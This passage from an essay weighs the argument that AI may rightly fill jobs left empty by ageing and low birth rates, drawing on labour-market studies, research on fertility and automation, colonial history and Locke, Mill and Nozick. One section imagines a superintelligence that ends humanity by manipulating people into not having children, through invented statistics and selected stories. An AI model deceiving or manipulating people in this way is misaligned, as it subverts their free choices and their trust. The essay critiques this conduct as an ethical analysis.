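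Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent from its 2022 level in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

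The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and much less because more of them left or lost their jobs. Attrition produces this pattern in payroll data. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent.

Overall employment figures can hide such a change. An essay from Andreessen's investment firm dismisses fears of mass job loss, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’* summarises its evidence. In surveys by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90 per cent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases. These results are compatible with the payroll data, because people aged 22 to 25 make up a small part of the workforce and older employees have mostly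 kept their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread displacement.

Demographic decline can't explain the gap. A smaller generation would mean fewer young workers in every job, but employment among people of the same age rose in some occupations and fell in others. Young people could have been avoiding exposed occupations out of fear of AI, but then employers would have been short of applicants and should have offered more pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment came through employment rather than base pay. This suggests that firms wanted fewer beginners, but it isn't conclusive, because starting salaries change slowly and the American growers found another way to cope with scarcity.

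### Is AI responsible?

Whether AI caused this is less certain. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, call the diagnosis flawed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also decline to claim that AI is the cause and describe their findings as patterns that other research will have to explain.

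Remote work is one plausible alternative explanation. Many of the tasks that a language model can do are also tasks that people can do from home, and beginners are harder to train over video than in person. Firms might therefore have stopped hiring graduates even without ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this with data on how much people in each occupation work remotely, and the gap remained. It also remained when they accounted for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates, and when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations.

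Employment fell for young workers where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. This difference is harder to explain without AI. Remote work doesn't obviously explain it, since an employee at home could use AI either way.

On the other hand, the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the education an occupation requires. Jobs for graduates may have been doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may affect graduates most because it is good at what they learned from books, in which case controlling for education would remove part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these possibilities.

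The timing and the sample also pose problems. The more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so it can't explain any decline from earlier in the year. The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

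AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, given the split between automating and assisting and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. It would be rash to attribute all 19 per cent to AI, but even a modest share matters for the vacancy premise, whose defenders need to show that AI goes where workers are missing. The best evidence so far on offices suggests that it affects young people who are available and looking for work.

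### People leave one kind of job and AI enters another

Industrial robots and language models replace different kinds of worker. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, ageing makes young and middle-aged manual workers scarce, and firms respond by developing industrial robots to do manual work. Language models have no comparable link to demography, because what they do well depends on which tasks people have already written down, not on which workers are scarce.

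Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge and grown among experienced workers where tacit knowledge matters more. When an accountant retires after thirty years, for example, the firm loses someone who can tell from a client's tone that the figures need a second look. Software is better at reconciling accounts, a task the firm would have given a new graduate, so it takes over entry-level work instead of filling the role the accountant left.

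METI's projection for 2040 shows the same mismatch nationwide, with too few frontline workers and too many clerks. An ageing country could cope with this if displaced or unhired office workers moved into the jobs that are short of people. Some will, and public policy can help them. But that would justify AI in offices on the grounds that it frees people for more urgent work, which is a different argument from filling vacant roles. Anyone who makes it would have to answer the objection of a young woman who trained as an accountant and doesn't want to do other work.

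AI-driven robots could narrow the mismatch, since they do physical work. Japanese companies increasingly describe them as a way to keep operating with fewer people. Hogil Doh of the investment firm Global Brain, quoted in The Indian Express, says companies are buying such robots as a "continuity tool" for factories, warehouses and infrastructure. The newspaper concludes that in Japan robots "are not replacing workers".

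That may turn out to be true, but the report contains no figures on employment. It gives companies' stated reasons for buying robots, and a company that wanted to cut its wage bill would have good reason to cite labour shortages instead. Factory automation is still the most advanced use, followed by logistics and services. The studies of Japanese nursing homes describe robots in use between 2017 and 2022, most of which did a single task, such as watching a bed. A robot that could do most of a carer's job would give managers the option of replacing staff, which they did not have in 2017. Until someone follows such robots and the staff around them for several years, the reassuring results from older machines are little more than a reason for hope about the new ones.

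South Korea shows how quickly unstaffed shops can spread once the technology is cheap. The South China Morning Post reports an estimate of 9,000 such shops at the end of 2024, and the payments company Samsung Card estimates that their number roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. A generation of shop assistants doesn't shrink by three quarters in five years, so demographic decline can't be the main reason for such fast growth, even if it contributes.

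### Three questions to ask

Anyone who hears that a machine is only filling a gap can ask three questions about the job.

1. Did human labour decline first? The number of people doing or seeking the work should have fallen before the machine arrived, and for some reason other than the employer's decision to hire fewer of them.
2. Did wages rise? The employer should have offered better pay or conditions and still failed to fill the post.
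3. Did applicants exist? There should have been nobody suitable who applied, or who would have applied if the employer had advertised the post on reasonable terms.

A real gap gives the answers yes, yes and no. The table applies the questions to the cases above.

| Case | Did human labour decline first? | Did wages rise? | Did applicants exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American farms after 1964 | Yes, because the law excluded the workers | No detectable rise | Yes, in Mexico |
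| Japanese factories, 1978–2017 | Not until the mid-1990s | Yes, but as a result of the robots | Yes, and firms hired more of them |
| Japanese nursing homes, 2017 | Yes, relative to the need for care | Pay was still close to the minimum wage | Some, once robots had made the work easier |
| Entry-level office jobs in the United States | No sign of it | No clear change in base pay | Probably |
| Unstaffed shops in South Korea | Partly | Yes, according to owners | Unclear |

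None of the five cases is a clear example of a machine filling a role that nobody was available to do. The nursing homes come closest, because too few people were meeting residents' needs, and the robots seem to have helped both residents and staff. The office jobs fit least well. Employers in the other cases can't defend the machine by saying that nobody was available. That doesn't mean they did anything wrong, since a machine may be welcome even where people were available.

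Applying these questions takes some judgement. Wages may stay flat during a real shortage, as they did on American farms, so an employer who never raised pay has not necessarily failed. The employer should then be judged on whether higher pay would have attracted anyone. An employer who brings in machines early, as firms in ageing countries tend to do, will fail the question about human labour at first but may pass it ten years later. The question about applicants is hardest to answer when nobody advertised the job, as at the robot café.

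Even so, an employer can produce evidence that a machine is filling a gap. The care home can show that it advertised its night shift for a year, offered a higher wage for the last six months, and got no replies. The town hall that gives its retired clerk's work to software can show that the clerk has gone, but a school-leaver has written to ask for the job.

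## Who or what emptied the places

The independence premise is that neither the AI nor those who deploy it caused the role to be empty. It rests on the ordinary principle that someone who helps to empty a place can't use its emptiness as an excuse for taking it. If the care home's manager had spent the year driving applicants away, the unanswered advertisements would be a poor defence, and the premise is meant to exclude such cases.

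American employment law applies this principle to vacancies. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a trucking company that had kept black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. The Court held that workers who had never applied for those jobs could still qualify for a remedy if they proved that they would have applied but for the discrimination. An employer whose discrimination deterred people from applying can't use the lack of applications as a defense.

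### How much cause, and what kind of fault

Someone who causes a vacancy can sometimes still cite it as a reason to bring in machines. Suppose the care home's night staff left because the manager kept changing their shifts at a day's notice. She can't justify buying robots by saying that nobody is available. Now suppose the staff left because an electronics plant opened across the valley and paid better. Years later the plant's owner starts making lifting robots, and the care home buys some. The owner helped to empty the night shift, perhaps more than a bad manager would have, but he can sell the robots with a clear conscience because offering people a better job wrongs nobody.

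Fault therefore matters more than the size of the contribution, though size matters too. If a region is short of 100 carers, and automation accounts for 3 per cent of the fall in births behind the shortage, nobody can say which three carers are missing because of it. Banning robots from all 100 posts on that ground would be absurd. But the companies behind the automation can't claim they had no part in the shortage, and once they know about their part, they have a reason to reduce it. A company that could not have foreseen the effect is less at fault than one that knows and carries on, and a company that welcomes the effect because it sells the remedy is most at fault.

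Other people's free choices also limit responsibility. If a woman with good information and real alternatives chooses an interesting job over having children, the firm that hired her has done nothing wrong. It is different if she wanted two children but stopped at one because her husband's factory automated and he could find only temporary work. To test the premise, we need to know how much technology lowers births and how freely people choose to have fewer children.

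Governments also deploy AI, and they can empty places without affecting births. If a government turns away foreign carers and holds down care home fees, then subsidises robots because carers are scarce, it has caused part of the scarcity itself. It may have good reasons for both restrictions, in which case it has done nothing wrong. But it has to give those reasons rather than point to falling birth rates.

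### Robots and births

The best evidence on automation and births concerns industrial robots. In *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021) compared 741 American commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work) from 2005 to 2016. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and the spread of robots in each industry. Robot adoption might be linked to local family life for other reasons, so they used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to isolate the part of adoption that came from technical progress.

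In the study, an increase of 1.9 robots per thousand workers lowered men's income by 5.8 per cent and women's by 1.6 per cent, though the figure for women could be due to chance. Divorce rose by 9 per cent and cohabitation by 10 per cent, while marriage fell by a statistically insignificant 1 per cent. Births to married women fell by 12 per cent and births to unmarried women rose by 15 per cent. Married women had more births to begin with, so the two changes cancelled out and the overall fertility rate did not change. The likely explanation is that men in industrial areas lost some of their economic advantage as husbands, so couples formed looser ties.

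The estimate is zero, but the margin of error allows a fall in overall fertility of up to roughly 7 per cent for every 1.9 robots added per thousand workers. American industry added only about 1.1 per thousand over the period, so the largest plausible fall is around 4 per cent. The true figure could equally be a small rise.

Averages for whole areas may hide workers who gain and workers who lose. *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026) followed individuals through population registers from 1994 to 2017. For a man in work, a standard increase in the robots used in his industry reduced the chance of becoming a father at any given time by about 4 per cent. The chance fell by 6 per cent for men with basic education but rose by 5 per cent for men with degrees, who were also less likely to divorce. People who had left a heavily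 robotised industry and were out of work fared worst, with the chance of a first child about 10 per cent lower for women and 9 per cent lower for men.

These effects are a burden for the people concerned, but they are too small to explain the fall in Sweden's fertility. The country's total fertility rate fell from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024, a drop of 28 per cent. If a fifth of Swedish men worked in robotised industries, a 4 per cent reduction in first births among them would lower first births nationally by less than 1 per cent. Matysiak and colleagues conclude that automation's contribution to the national decline appears limited.

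They also summarise earlier research on European regions, which found that robots reduced fertility where many people worked in industry or had little education, while fertility rose in more prosperous places. Of the six countries covered, robots had a detectable effect on total fertility only in Italy, where one more robot per 10,000 workers lowered the rate by about 0.0012 children per woman. Thirty more robots per 10,000 workers would lower it by about 0.035, whereas Italy's rate is more than 0.6 below replacement level.

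Some of these births may only have been postponed. Costanzo's *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* finds that automation shifts the age at which women have their first child. But a delay can become permanent. In his model, the changes in timing are associated with different rates of childlessness among women with middling or higher education, though hardly at all among the least educated.

### The iPhone may have mattered more

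The smartphone may be a better technology to examine than robots. *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) attributes a much larger fall in births to smartphones. The American general fertility rate (births per thousand women aged 15 to 44) held roughly steady from 1980 to 2007, then fell 22 per cent by 2024. It kept falling through the long economic recovery of the 2010s, so the 2008 recession can't be the whole explanation.

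From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's mobile network. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where that network covered more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10 per cent. In the high-coverage counties, births fell by an extra 4.5 to 8 per cent among women aged 15 to 19 and by an extra 3.2 to 6.6 per cent among those aged 20 to 24, with smaller effects at older ages. They calculate that the iPhone accounts for 33 to 52 per cent of the national decline between 2007 and 2011. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which could not offer the iPhone until 2011, had no such effect.

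This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the counties differed to begin with. On average, 66 per cent of people in covered counties lived in urban areas, compared with 28 per cent in uncovered ones. Myers and Hooper reweighted the data to make the groups comparable, but as Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026) points out, they can't completely rule out other differences that would have made births fall faster where AT&T had coverage. The result for 2007 to 2011 also can't simply be extended to the whole decline since.

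If the estimate is right, the iPhone would be starting to leave places in the workforce empty about now, since the children missing from 2008 would have turned 18 in 2026. Some of the companies that spread smartphones, such as Google with Android, also build the AI that might fill those places. These companies may therefore have helped cause the shortage, whether or not they are to blame for it.

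It is harder to establish that the phone sellers were at fault. In 2007 none of them could reasonably have expected phones to reduce births. According to Axios, Myers proposes that "people just aren't forming the relationships that result in children" because young adults spend more time alone or meet friends online. Nobody deceived them about parenthood. The decline has also been steepest among teenagers and in unintended births, and many of the young women concerned were presumably glad not to be pregnant. A company that now designs its product to keep lonely people at home, knowing that this reduces their chances of meeting anyone, would have much less of an excuse.

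### What AI itself can have done so far

Generative AI can't have caused today's labour shortages by lowering the birth rate. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so any child whose conception it prevented would have been born in the second half of 2023 at the earliest and would not have turned 20 until 2043. A care home that buys a robot in 2026 is responding to low birth rates from long before ChatGPT existed.

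Even if AI did not cause the earlier fall in births, it could well affect births from now on. Young people seeking office jobs exposed to AI are already finding fewer openings, at an age when many would otherwise be saving for a home or looking for a partner. The Washington Examiner's *AI anxiety is undermining families*, an opinion piece in favour of payments to parents, cites Deutsche Bank research in which 24 per cent of workers under 35 were deeply concerned about losing their job to AI, compared with 10 per cent of those over 55.

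Worry alone may affect births less than the headline suggests. In Costanzo's simulations, changes in what a child costs women have a pronounced effect on when they have children, while uncertainty has only a minimal one. In the Swedish figures, the reductions in births are also much larger among people out of work than among those still employed in robotised industries, although people who lose their jobs may differ in other ways. If AI reduces births, it will probably do so more by leaving young people without secure work than by frightening those who have it. Robots are also an imperfect guide to AI's effects, because AI may now be harming graduates, whose families benefited from robots.

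AI companions could have an effect more like the smartphone's, though they offer a substitute for a partner rather than a distraction from looking for one. But someone who uses a companion might otherwise have stayed alone, or might use it to practise talking to people. The research on robots and phones can't show which is more common.

Employers can empty roles faster by ending junior hiring than a fall in births would. Suppose accountancy firms stop hiring graduates in 2024 because software does the junior work. By 2039 few accountants will have fifteen years' experience, and the firms may truthfully say that nobody is available for senior posts. But they will have caused the shortage themselves, four years before AI could have reduced the number of 20-year-olds in the workforce by lowering births. Each firm can reply that it trained only a handful of people and that its own decision made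 no difference. The firms can't say that about their combined decisions, and someone who wanted to enter the profession in 2024 can reasonably object if they do.

### How many of the missing children were wanted?

The companies' defence is strongest if people simply want fewer children than their grandparents did. For its 2025 report on world population, the UN Population Fund asked more than 14,000 people in 14 countries how many children they wanted and how many they expected to have. Nearly one in five adults of reproductive age expected not to have the number they wanted, and most of these expected too few rather than too many. Among people over 50, whose families were largely complete, 31 per cent had had fewer children than they considered ideal. When people gave reasons for having smaller families than they wished, 39 per cent mentioned money and 21 per cent unemployment or insecure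 work.

American figures appear to show an even wider gap. The Washington Examiner compares a 2023 Gallup poll, in which people's ideal family had 2.7 children on average, with the 2024 fertility rate of 1.6, and concludes that the average woman has one child fewer than she wanted. This overstates the evidence, because Gallup asks about the ideal number for a family in general, and a woman can think three children is ideal but want none herself. The fertility rate also falls temporarily when women postpone births, even if they go on to have as many children as their mothers.

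Partey (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, uses a national survey of family growth to compare generations of American women at the same age. She concludes that fertility has declined because younger women want children much less than earlier generations did and because having children has become medically more difficult. Low fertility in the United States is therefore only partly a choice.

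Circumstances can shape what people want. A woman who at 22 sees no prospect of a steady job or an affordable flat may stop wanting children, and truthfully tell an interviewer so. Economists call this an adaptive preference, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. But it would be insulting to treat every childless woman as a disappointed mother, particularly when contraception, education and careers have let many women live as they wish for the first time. A fair test is whether a woman without children would want them if she had a secure job and a home, but surveys seldom include that question.

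A child who was never conceived may have no complaint, but a living couple who wanted a second child and couldn't afford one can have one. Their complaint is justified if a company broke its obligations to them, or if a government let others take the gains from automation while they bore the losses. They don't have a justified complaint against every employer who automated, just as the old baker didn't have one against his rival. A successionist making the vacancy argument has to answer the justified complaints before claiming that such couples freely chose not to have another child.

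### Persuaded, manipulated or sterilised

So far technology has lowered births as a side effect, if at all. Philosophers of human extinction have imagined a superintelligence that lowers births on purpose, by convincing everyone on Earth that being born is always a harm and that having children is therefore wrong. People stop having children, and humanity dies out without violence over about 120 years. If machines took over each role as its last holder died, they would be filling real vacancies, but ones that machines had caused.

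If a superintelligence persuaded people to stop having children, whether it wronged anyone would depend on how it persuaded them. Suppose it offers arguments it has good reason to think sound, presents the best objections, and leaves people free to disagree. Each couple then decides for themselves, and it is hard to see what complaint they could have. One might still think the end of humanity a terrible loss, but of impersonal value, and not a wrong to the people persuaded.

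Now suppose the machine gets the same result by showing a lonely man only stories of miserable parents, inventing statistics about unhappy children, and messaging his girlfriend on the evenings when she is most tired. They still decide, but on material the machine has doctored to produce one decision. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if they knew about it. A sound argument is no weaker when the listener knows why the speaker is making it, but the stories would lose most of their force if the man knew how the machine had picked them. The test isn't perfect, since flattering advertisements can work even on people who know they are being flattered.

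Unlike a human preacher, a superintelligence might be able to convince anyone of anything, in which case its success would be no evidence that its argument was sound. A child's failure to find a flaw in a grandmaster's chess plan doesn't show that the plan has none. Even an AI that intended to be honest could mislead people, so they would need some way to check its argument, such as plenty of time and independent advisers, or rival AI systems with an equal chance to argue the opposite case. The need is greater because the AI stands to inherit every role that people leave. An AI that talks humanity out of having children deserves at least as much suspicion as a doctor who receives a surprisingly large gift from a patient. English courts presume that the doctor influenced her improperly unless he can show that she decided freely.

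Forced sterilisation can remove a population without any decision by its members. A critic of AI succession asks us to imagine chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas grow intelligent and morally good, sterilise the chimps peacefully and take over the planet. No chimp dies early, and the last of them may live in comfort. Once the chimps are gone, the llamas can truthfully say that they are using forests nobody else needs.

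The llamas have nevertheless wronged every chimp they sterilised. The wrong is done to living chimps, so it doesn't depend on whether their grandchildren ever exist. It isn't excused by the llamas being good company or better at running the planet. Their best defence is that the chimps were eating them. That entitles them to escape, and probably to restrain the chimps, but not to end the chimps' line when a fence would protect them. The same critic would accept a very gradual change in which each generation produced and approved of the next, but the llamas never asked for the chimps' approval.

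To make the case resemble the smartphone, suppose the llamas sterilise nobody but build feeding stations so entertaining that the chimps stop looking for mates. At first the llamas don't realise what is happening. They empty part of the forest but, like the owner of the electronics plant, are not at fault. Later they notice that there are few infants, understand why, and begin dividing up the trees. From then on they can't treat the empty trees as luck. They owe the chimps at least an explanation and a chance to do something about it, and if they make the stations more absorbing instead, they are close to manipulation.

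### Land that settlers called empty

People have justified taking land by saying it was empty. John Winthrop, who led the Puritan settlers of Massachusetts from 1630, argued that the native people had no full title to land they had not enclosed or stocked with cattle. He considered such land *vacuum domicilium*, roughly "empty of dwellings", and open to anyone who would improve it. In 1634, after a smallpox epidemic, he wrote to a correspondent in England that nearly all the natives were dead, and so "the Lord hath cleared our title to what we possess".

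The British took possession of Australia as if it had no owners, a doctrine later called *terra nullius*, or land belonging to no one. The High Court rejected the doctrine in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* in 1992. Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people from the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait had claimed the land their families had long gardened and handed down. The judges held, by six to one, that the Crown's sovereignty had not by itself extinguished their title.

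The most obvious fault in these claims is that the land was not empty. People in Massachusetts grew maize, hunted and moved between settlements with the seasons. Winthrop could overlook this because he had chosen fences and cattle as the test of ownership, which suited English farmers. An employer does something similar, on a much smaller scale, when he defines "available" workers as those willing to work nights for the minimum wage and then reports that there are none.

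The newcomers had also helped to empty the land, since Europeans had brought smallpox to America. Winthrop had not set out to spread it and took it for an act of God. If only blameworthy causes counted, he would satisfy the independence premise. His title was still bad, because survivors who had used the land had a claim to it. Being innocent of a man's death doesn't entitle anyone to his house while his family is living in it. Likewise, a company that had nothing to do with falling birth rates gains no right to a post that a living person can reasonably claim.

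Finally, the claim became permanent. A settler who planted an abandoned field for a season could have given it back when its owners recovered. Instead the colonists passed the land to their heirs or sold it, and every sale made its return harder. Even *Mabo* could not undo this, because a government's valid grant of full ownership to someone else extinguished native title. Any peaceful handover to AI also raises the question of whether people could reclaim their roles, and the Australian case gives a reason to settle it before the handover begins.

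The parallel fails because births that never take place dispossess nobody. The people who died of smallpox had homes and children, and the survivors lost particular fields and hunting grounds. If a Japanese town shrinks because its residents want small families, a robot on the night shift is not a colonist, and calling it one would insult the victims of colonisation. The historical objection has force only where a living person has a claim, such as the school-leaver who wrote to the town hall about the clerk's job.

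## What living people lose when AI fills an empty place

The no-injury premise is that filling an empty role gives no living person a justified complaint. The clerk's job at the town hall already puts this in doubt, because a school-leaver asked for it. The night shift at the care home is a harder test. If nobody will take the shift on any reasonable terms and the home buys a machine to do it, a day-shift carer who never wanted to work nights keeps her job. She may still lose something, because a home that can't fill its posts has to treat its remaining carers well, and buying machines reduces that pressure.

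### Wages after the Black Death

England after the Black Death is the best-known case of workers gaining from scarcity. The plague arrived in 1348 and killed around 55 per cent of the population, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020). It left land, tools and buildings untouched, so each survivor had more of them to work with. At first, crops went unharvested, prices rose by 27 per cent in two years, and real wages (what a worker's pay will buy) fell by about 20 per cent. Real wages then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century and fell again as the population recovered.

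Edward III's government tried to stop pay from rising. The *Ordinance of Laborers* (1349) obliged every able-bodied man and woman under sixty who had no land, trade or other means of support to work for whoever required them, at the wages customary in 1346–47. Those who refused went to gaol. Employers who paid more owed a penalty of double the amount, and nobody could give alms to a beggar who was fit to work. Two years later the Commons complained that servants were holding out for two or three times the old rates. *The Statute of Labourers* (1351) therefore fixed pay for each job, such as 5 pence an acre for mowing, and ordered every village to build stocks for those who would not swear to obey.

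Jedwab and colleagues find that the law held wages down in the 1350s but had less effect afterwards. Court records from Lincolnshire in the 1370s suggest why. Employers needed workers, and they broke the law as readily as workers did. Three men took 8 pence an acre for mowing in 1373. The next year Alice Redhed, who had agreed to work through the autumn at the legal wage, left to earn more outside the town, and the court heard that she had harmed her employer by leaving. One man had lured away his neighbour's servant with better pay.

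Some workers waited much longer than others for higher pay. In *Wages and Labour Relations in the Middle Ages*, Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs (2023) studied farm servants whom lords hired for up to a year at a time and paid mostly in grain. Grain protected a servant when food was expensive, but it was hard to move or turn into savings, so it also tied him to his lord. The shortage of workers after the plague did not raise these servants' pay until several decades later, when they could credibly threaten to leave. By then food was cheaper and they had other jobs or land to go to, so they could demand more and ask for the increase in cash.

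Historians still disagree about how much workers gained. Most of the wage figures come from building sites and large farms, and they don't show how many days a year people worked. In Spain, where labour had been scarce even before the plague, real wages fell for the rest of the century as farming and trade declined.

Workers in a shrinking rich country should also expect less from scarcity than the plague's survivors got, even without AI. A medieval labourer gained largely because there was suddenly more land for each person, and land matters less today. Jedwab and colleagues use a formula by the economists Weil and Wilde to estimate the effect. Let *s* be the share of income that comes from land and natural resources, and let *n* be the old population divided by the new one. If other inputs can replace land fairly easily, income per head is multiplied by

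(1 − *s* + *s*√*n*)².

In today's poor countries *s* is about 0.3, so halving the population would make people 26 per cent richer. For an economy that relies mainly on industry and services, a rough guess for *s* is 0.05, which would make them only 4 per cent richer. Pay in a job that is short of workers can still rise much more, unless something else can do the job.

### A machine that caps the wage

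Suppose a town's care homes want (2,100 − *w*)/10 night carers when the wage is *w* yen an hour, and (*w* − 900)/10 people are willing to do the work. At 1,500 yen, both numbers are 60. Then half the town's potential carers retire, so only (*w* − 900)/20 people are willing. At 1,500 yen, the homes can now find only 30 of the 60 carers they want. Without machines, they raise pay to 1,700 yen, at which they want 40 carers and 40 people are willing to work.

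Now a machine becomes available that does the same work for 1,600 yen an hour. No home will pay a person more than that, so the wage is capped at 1,600 yen. In general, the wage is the lower of 1,700 yen and the machine's hourly cost. The table compares this with a much cheaper machine, and with a kind of AI that can't do the carer's job but makes an hour of her work worth 300 yen more to the home.

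| Situation | Wage (yen) | Human carers | Machines | Posts filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the retirements | 1,500 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| After them, without AI | 1,700 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Machine costs 1,600 yen | 1,600 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Machine costs 1,300 yen | 1,300 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| AI makes carers more productive | 1,900 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

When the machine costs 1,600 yen an hour, the homes can truthfully say that they were 30 carers short, raised pay, and dismissed nobody. Ten of the 15 machines do work that would otherwise have gone undone. The other five do work that people would have done at 1,700 yen, and the 35 remaining carers earn 100 yen an hour less than they would have without the machines. If the machine's cost falls to 1,300 yen, carers earn less than they did before the shortage began, and ten of the 30 who would have worked for 1,500 yen leave without being dismissed.

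Andreessen claims that the remaining workers will be "at a premium". This is true in the last row of the table, where AI complements the carers and their pay rises more than it would from scarcity alone, but it is false, or true only up to a ceiling, where AI can substitute for them. The earlier studies of Japanese nursing homes found more staff in homes with robots, which suggests that those robots were complements. But if a tool helps each carer watch twice as many beds and the number of beds is fixed, the homes may want fewer carers.

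Lenny's Newsletter lists "Don't be fungible" as the career advice Andreessen keeps coming back to. An employer can exchange a fungible worker for another without noticing the difference, so the advice implies that only people whom nothing can replace earn a premium. A carer can follow it by learning to do what machines can't, but she has no control over what they will be able to do in ten years or how much they will cost.

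### Losing a rise you expected

At 1,600 yen, the carers earn more than they did before the retirements but less than they would have earned without the machine. So they have lost only a gain they might have expected, and people often lose such gains without being wronged. For example, a man who expects to inherit his uncle's house may lose it when the uncle marries at seventy, but he has no grounds for complaint against the uncle's new wife.

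John Stuart Mill thought the same about competition. In *On Liberty* (1859), he observed that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort. But he argued that society "admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this loss, because everyone does better if people can pursue their aims without worrying about causing it. He made an exception for success won by fraud, treachery or force.

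Mill's exception explains what was wrong with the English labour laws. The mower lost the raise that scarcity would have brought him because a statute held his pay to 5 pence an acre, and the carer loses hers because competition from a machine keeps her pay at 1,600 yen. But the law threatened the mower with prison if he asked for more, and Alice Redhed faced a court for taking a better job. Nobody forces the carer to stay. She can ask for 1,700 yen, and the home can decline because a machine is cheaper, just as customers can leave the old baker for the new one. On Mill's view, fair competition from a machine does not wrong her.

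However, she can become entitled to a gain she expected. If the manager promised to raise pay to 1,700 yen once the shift had gone unfilled for a year, buying a machine in the eleventh month to avoid the raise would be treachery in Mill's sense. Governments can create similar obligations. Suppose a health ministry advertises a shortage of nurses, and a woman borrows money and trains for three years because of it. If the ministry was already planning to subsidise machines for the same posts, she can complain that the ministry misled her, but she has no complaint against the machine's maker.

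Subsidies raise a further problem even where nobody made a promise. If the machine costs 1,800 yen an hour without a subsidy, the homes won't buy it, and carers' pay reaches 1,700. A public subsidy of 200 yen lowers the machine's price to 1,600 and carers' pay to the same level, and the carers fund part of that subsidy through their taxes. This isn't fair competition in Mill's sense. A government may still be justified in subsidizing the machine for the sake of the people who need care, but it then owes the carers that explanation and can't simply tell them they lost to a better rival.

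Mill permits these disappointments because doing so serves "the general interest of mankind", so his own reasoning would no longer justify them if that changed. Losing is easiest to accept when people can try again elsewhere, as when a candidate who fails one examination sits another or someone who loses a customer looks for a new one. It is less clear how Mill could justify the loss to someone when machines outperform her at everything she can do.

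### Enough, and as good

John Locke set a stricter condition than Mill, though he was writing about land, not jobs. In the *Second Treatise* (1689), he asks how anyone can come to own part of a world that God gave to everybody. He answers that a person comes to own a thing by working on it, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". Someone who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because the next person has the whole river left. Locke says that people likewise have no reason to complain about land being taken if they have as good a chance to improve land as the first taker had. This is close to the no-injury premise, but it depends on enough being left for others, and of the same quality.

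Machines can fill some empty posts without breaking Locke's condition. When more people retire than start work, machines can make up the difference and still leave a post for every newcomer. But Locke required that what is left for others be as good, as well as enough. If machines take the clerical work and leave the night shifts, a school-leaver can find a job, but it will be worse than the jobs the machines took. A country can therefore be short of workers overall and still fail Locke's test for many of its young people.

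Locke applied a different rule to land that people already shared by agreement, such as an English village common. Nobody could fence off part of it without the other commoners' consent, because what remained would not be as good for them as the whole had been. A town hall is more like such a common than like wilderness. Its posts exist because the residents pay for them, and some residents hope to hold them one day, so there is a case for asking the residents before a machine takes one over permanently.

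Robert Nozick noticed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that Locke's condition seems to forbid too much. Suppose good jobs run out, and Zoe is the first applicant to find none left. Whoever took the last one left her with nothing and so broke the condition. Whoever took the job before that left only one, which nobody could take without wronging Zoe, so they also failed to leave enough for the next person. The same reasoning applies to every earlier taker, back to the first. Applied to machines, the condition would forbid even the first machine from taking a job if jobs were ever going to run out, however many were left at the time.

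Nozick therefore preferred a weaker reading: taking something must not leave other people worse off overall than if it had stayed free for everyone to use. Losing the chance to take it yourself doesn't count as a loss, and other kinds of benefits can make up for losses that do count. Locke had already reasoned this way. He claimed that cultivated land yields at least ten times as much as uncultivated land, so a man who encloses ten acres in effect gives ninety to mankind, and that a king in America lived worse than an English day labourer.

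Andreessen offers a modern version of this. According to Fortune (2025), he predicts that if AI threatened jobs on a large scale, prices would collapse and things that now cost $100 would sell for a penny. The carer who earns 1,600 yen instead of 1,700 would then be much better off, since a 6 per cent fall in the prices she pays would make up for her loss. Some things she buys, such as a flat near her parents, may not get cheaper. A person with no wage gains nothing from low prices unless she has another source of income. Nozick's test is therefore easy to meet for most people who keep their jobs, but for people who never find one, meeting it depends on public policy.

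The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with leaving things unowned, and ignores other forms of ownership. The same objection applies to machines. The carer may be better off than if nobody had invented the machine, and still ask why she is worse off than if the homes had bought it and shared the savings with her. Nozick would say that the savings belong to whoever bought the machine. But he can't establish that by showing that the machine left nobody worse off.

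### Jobs as assets

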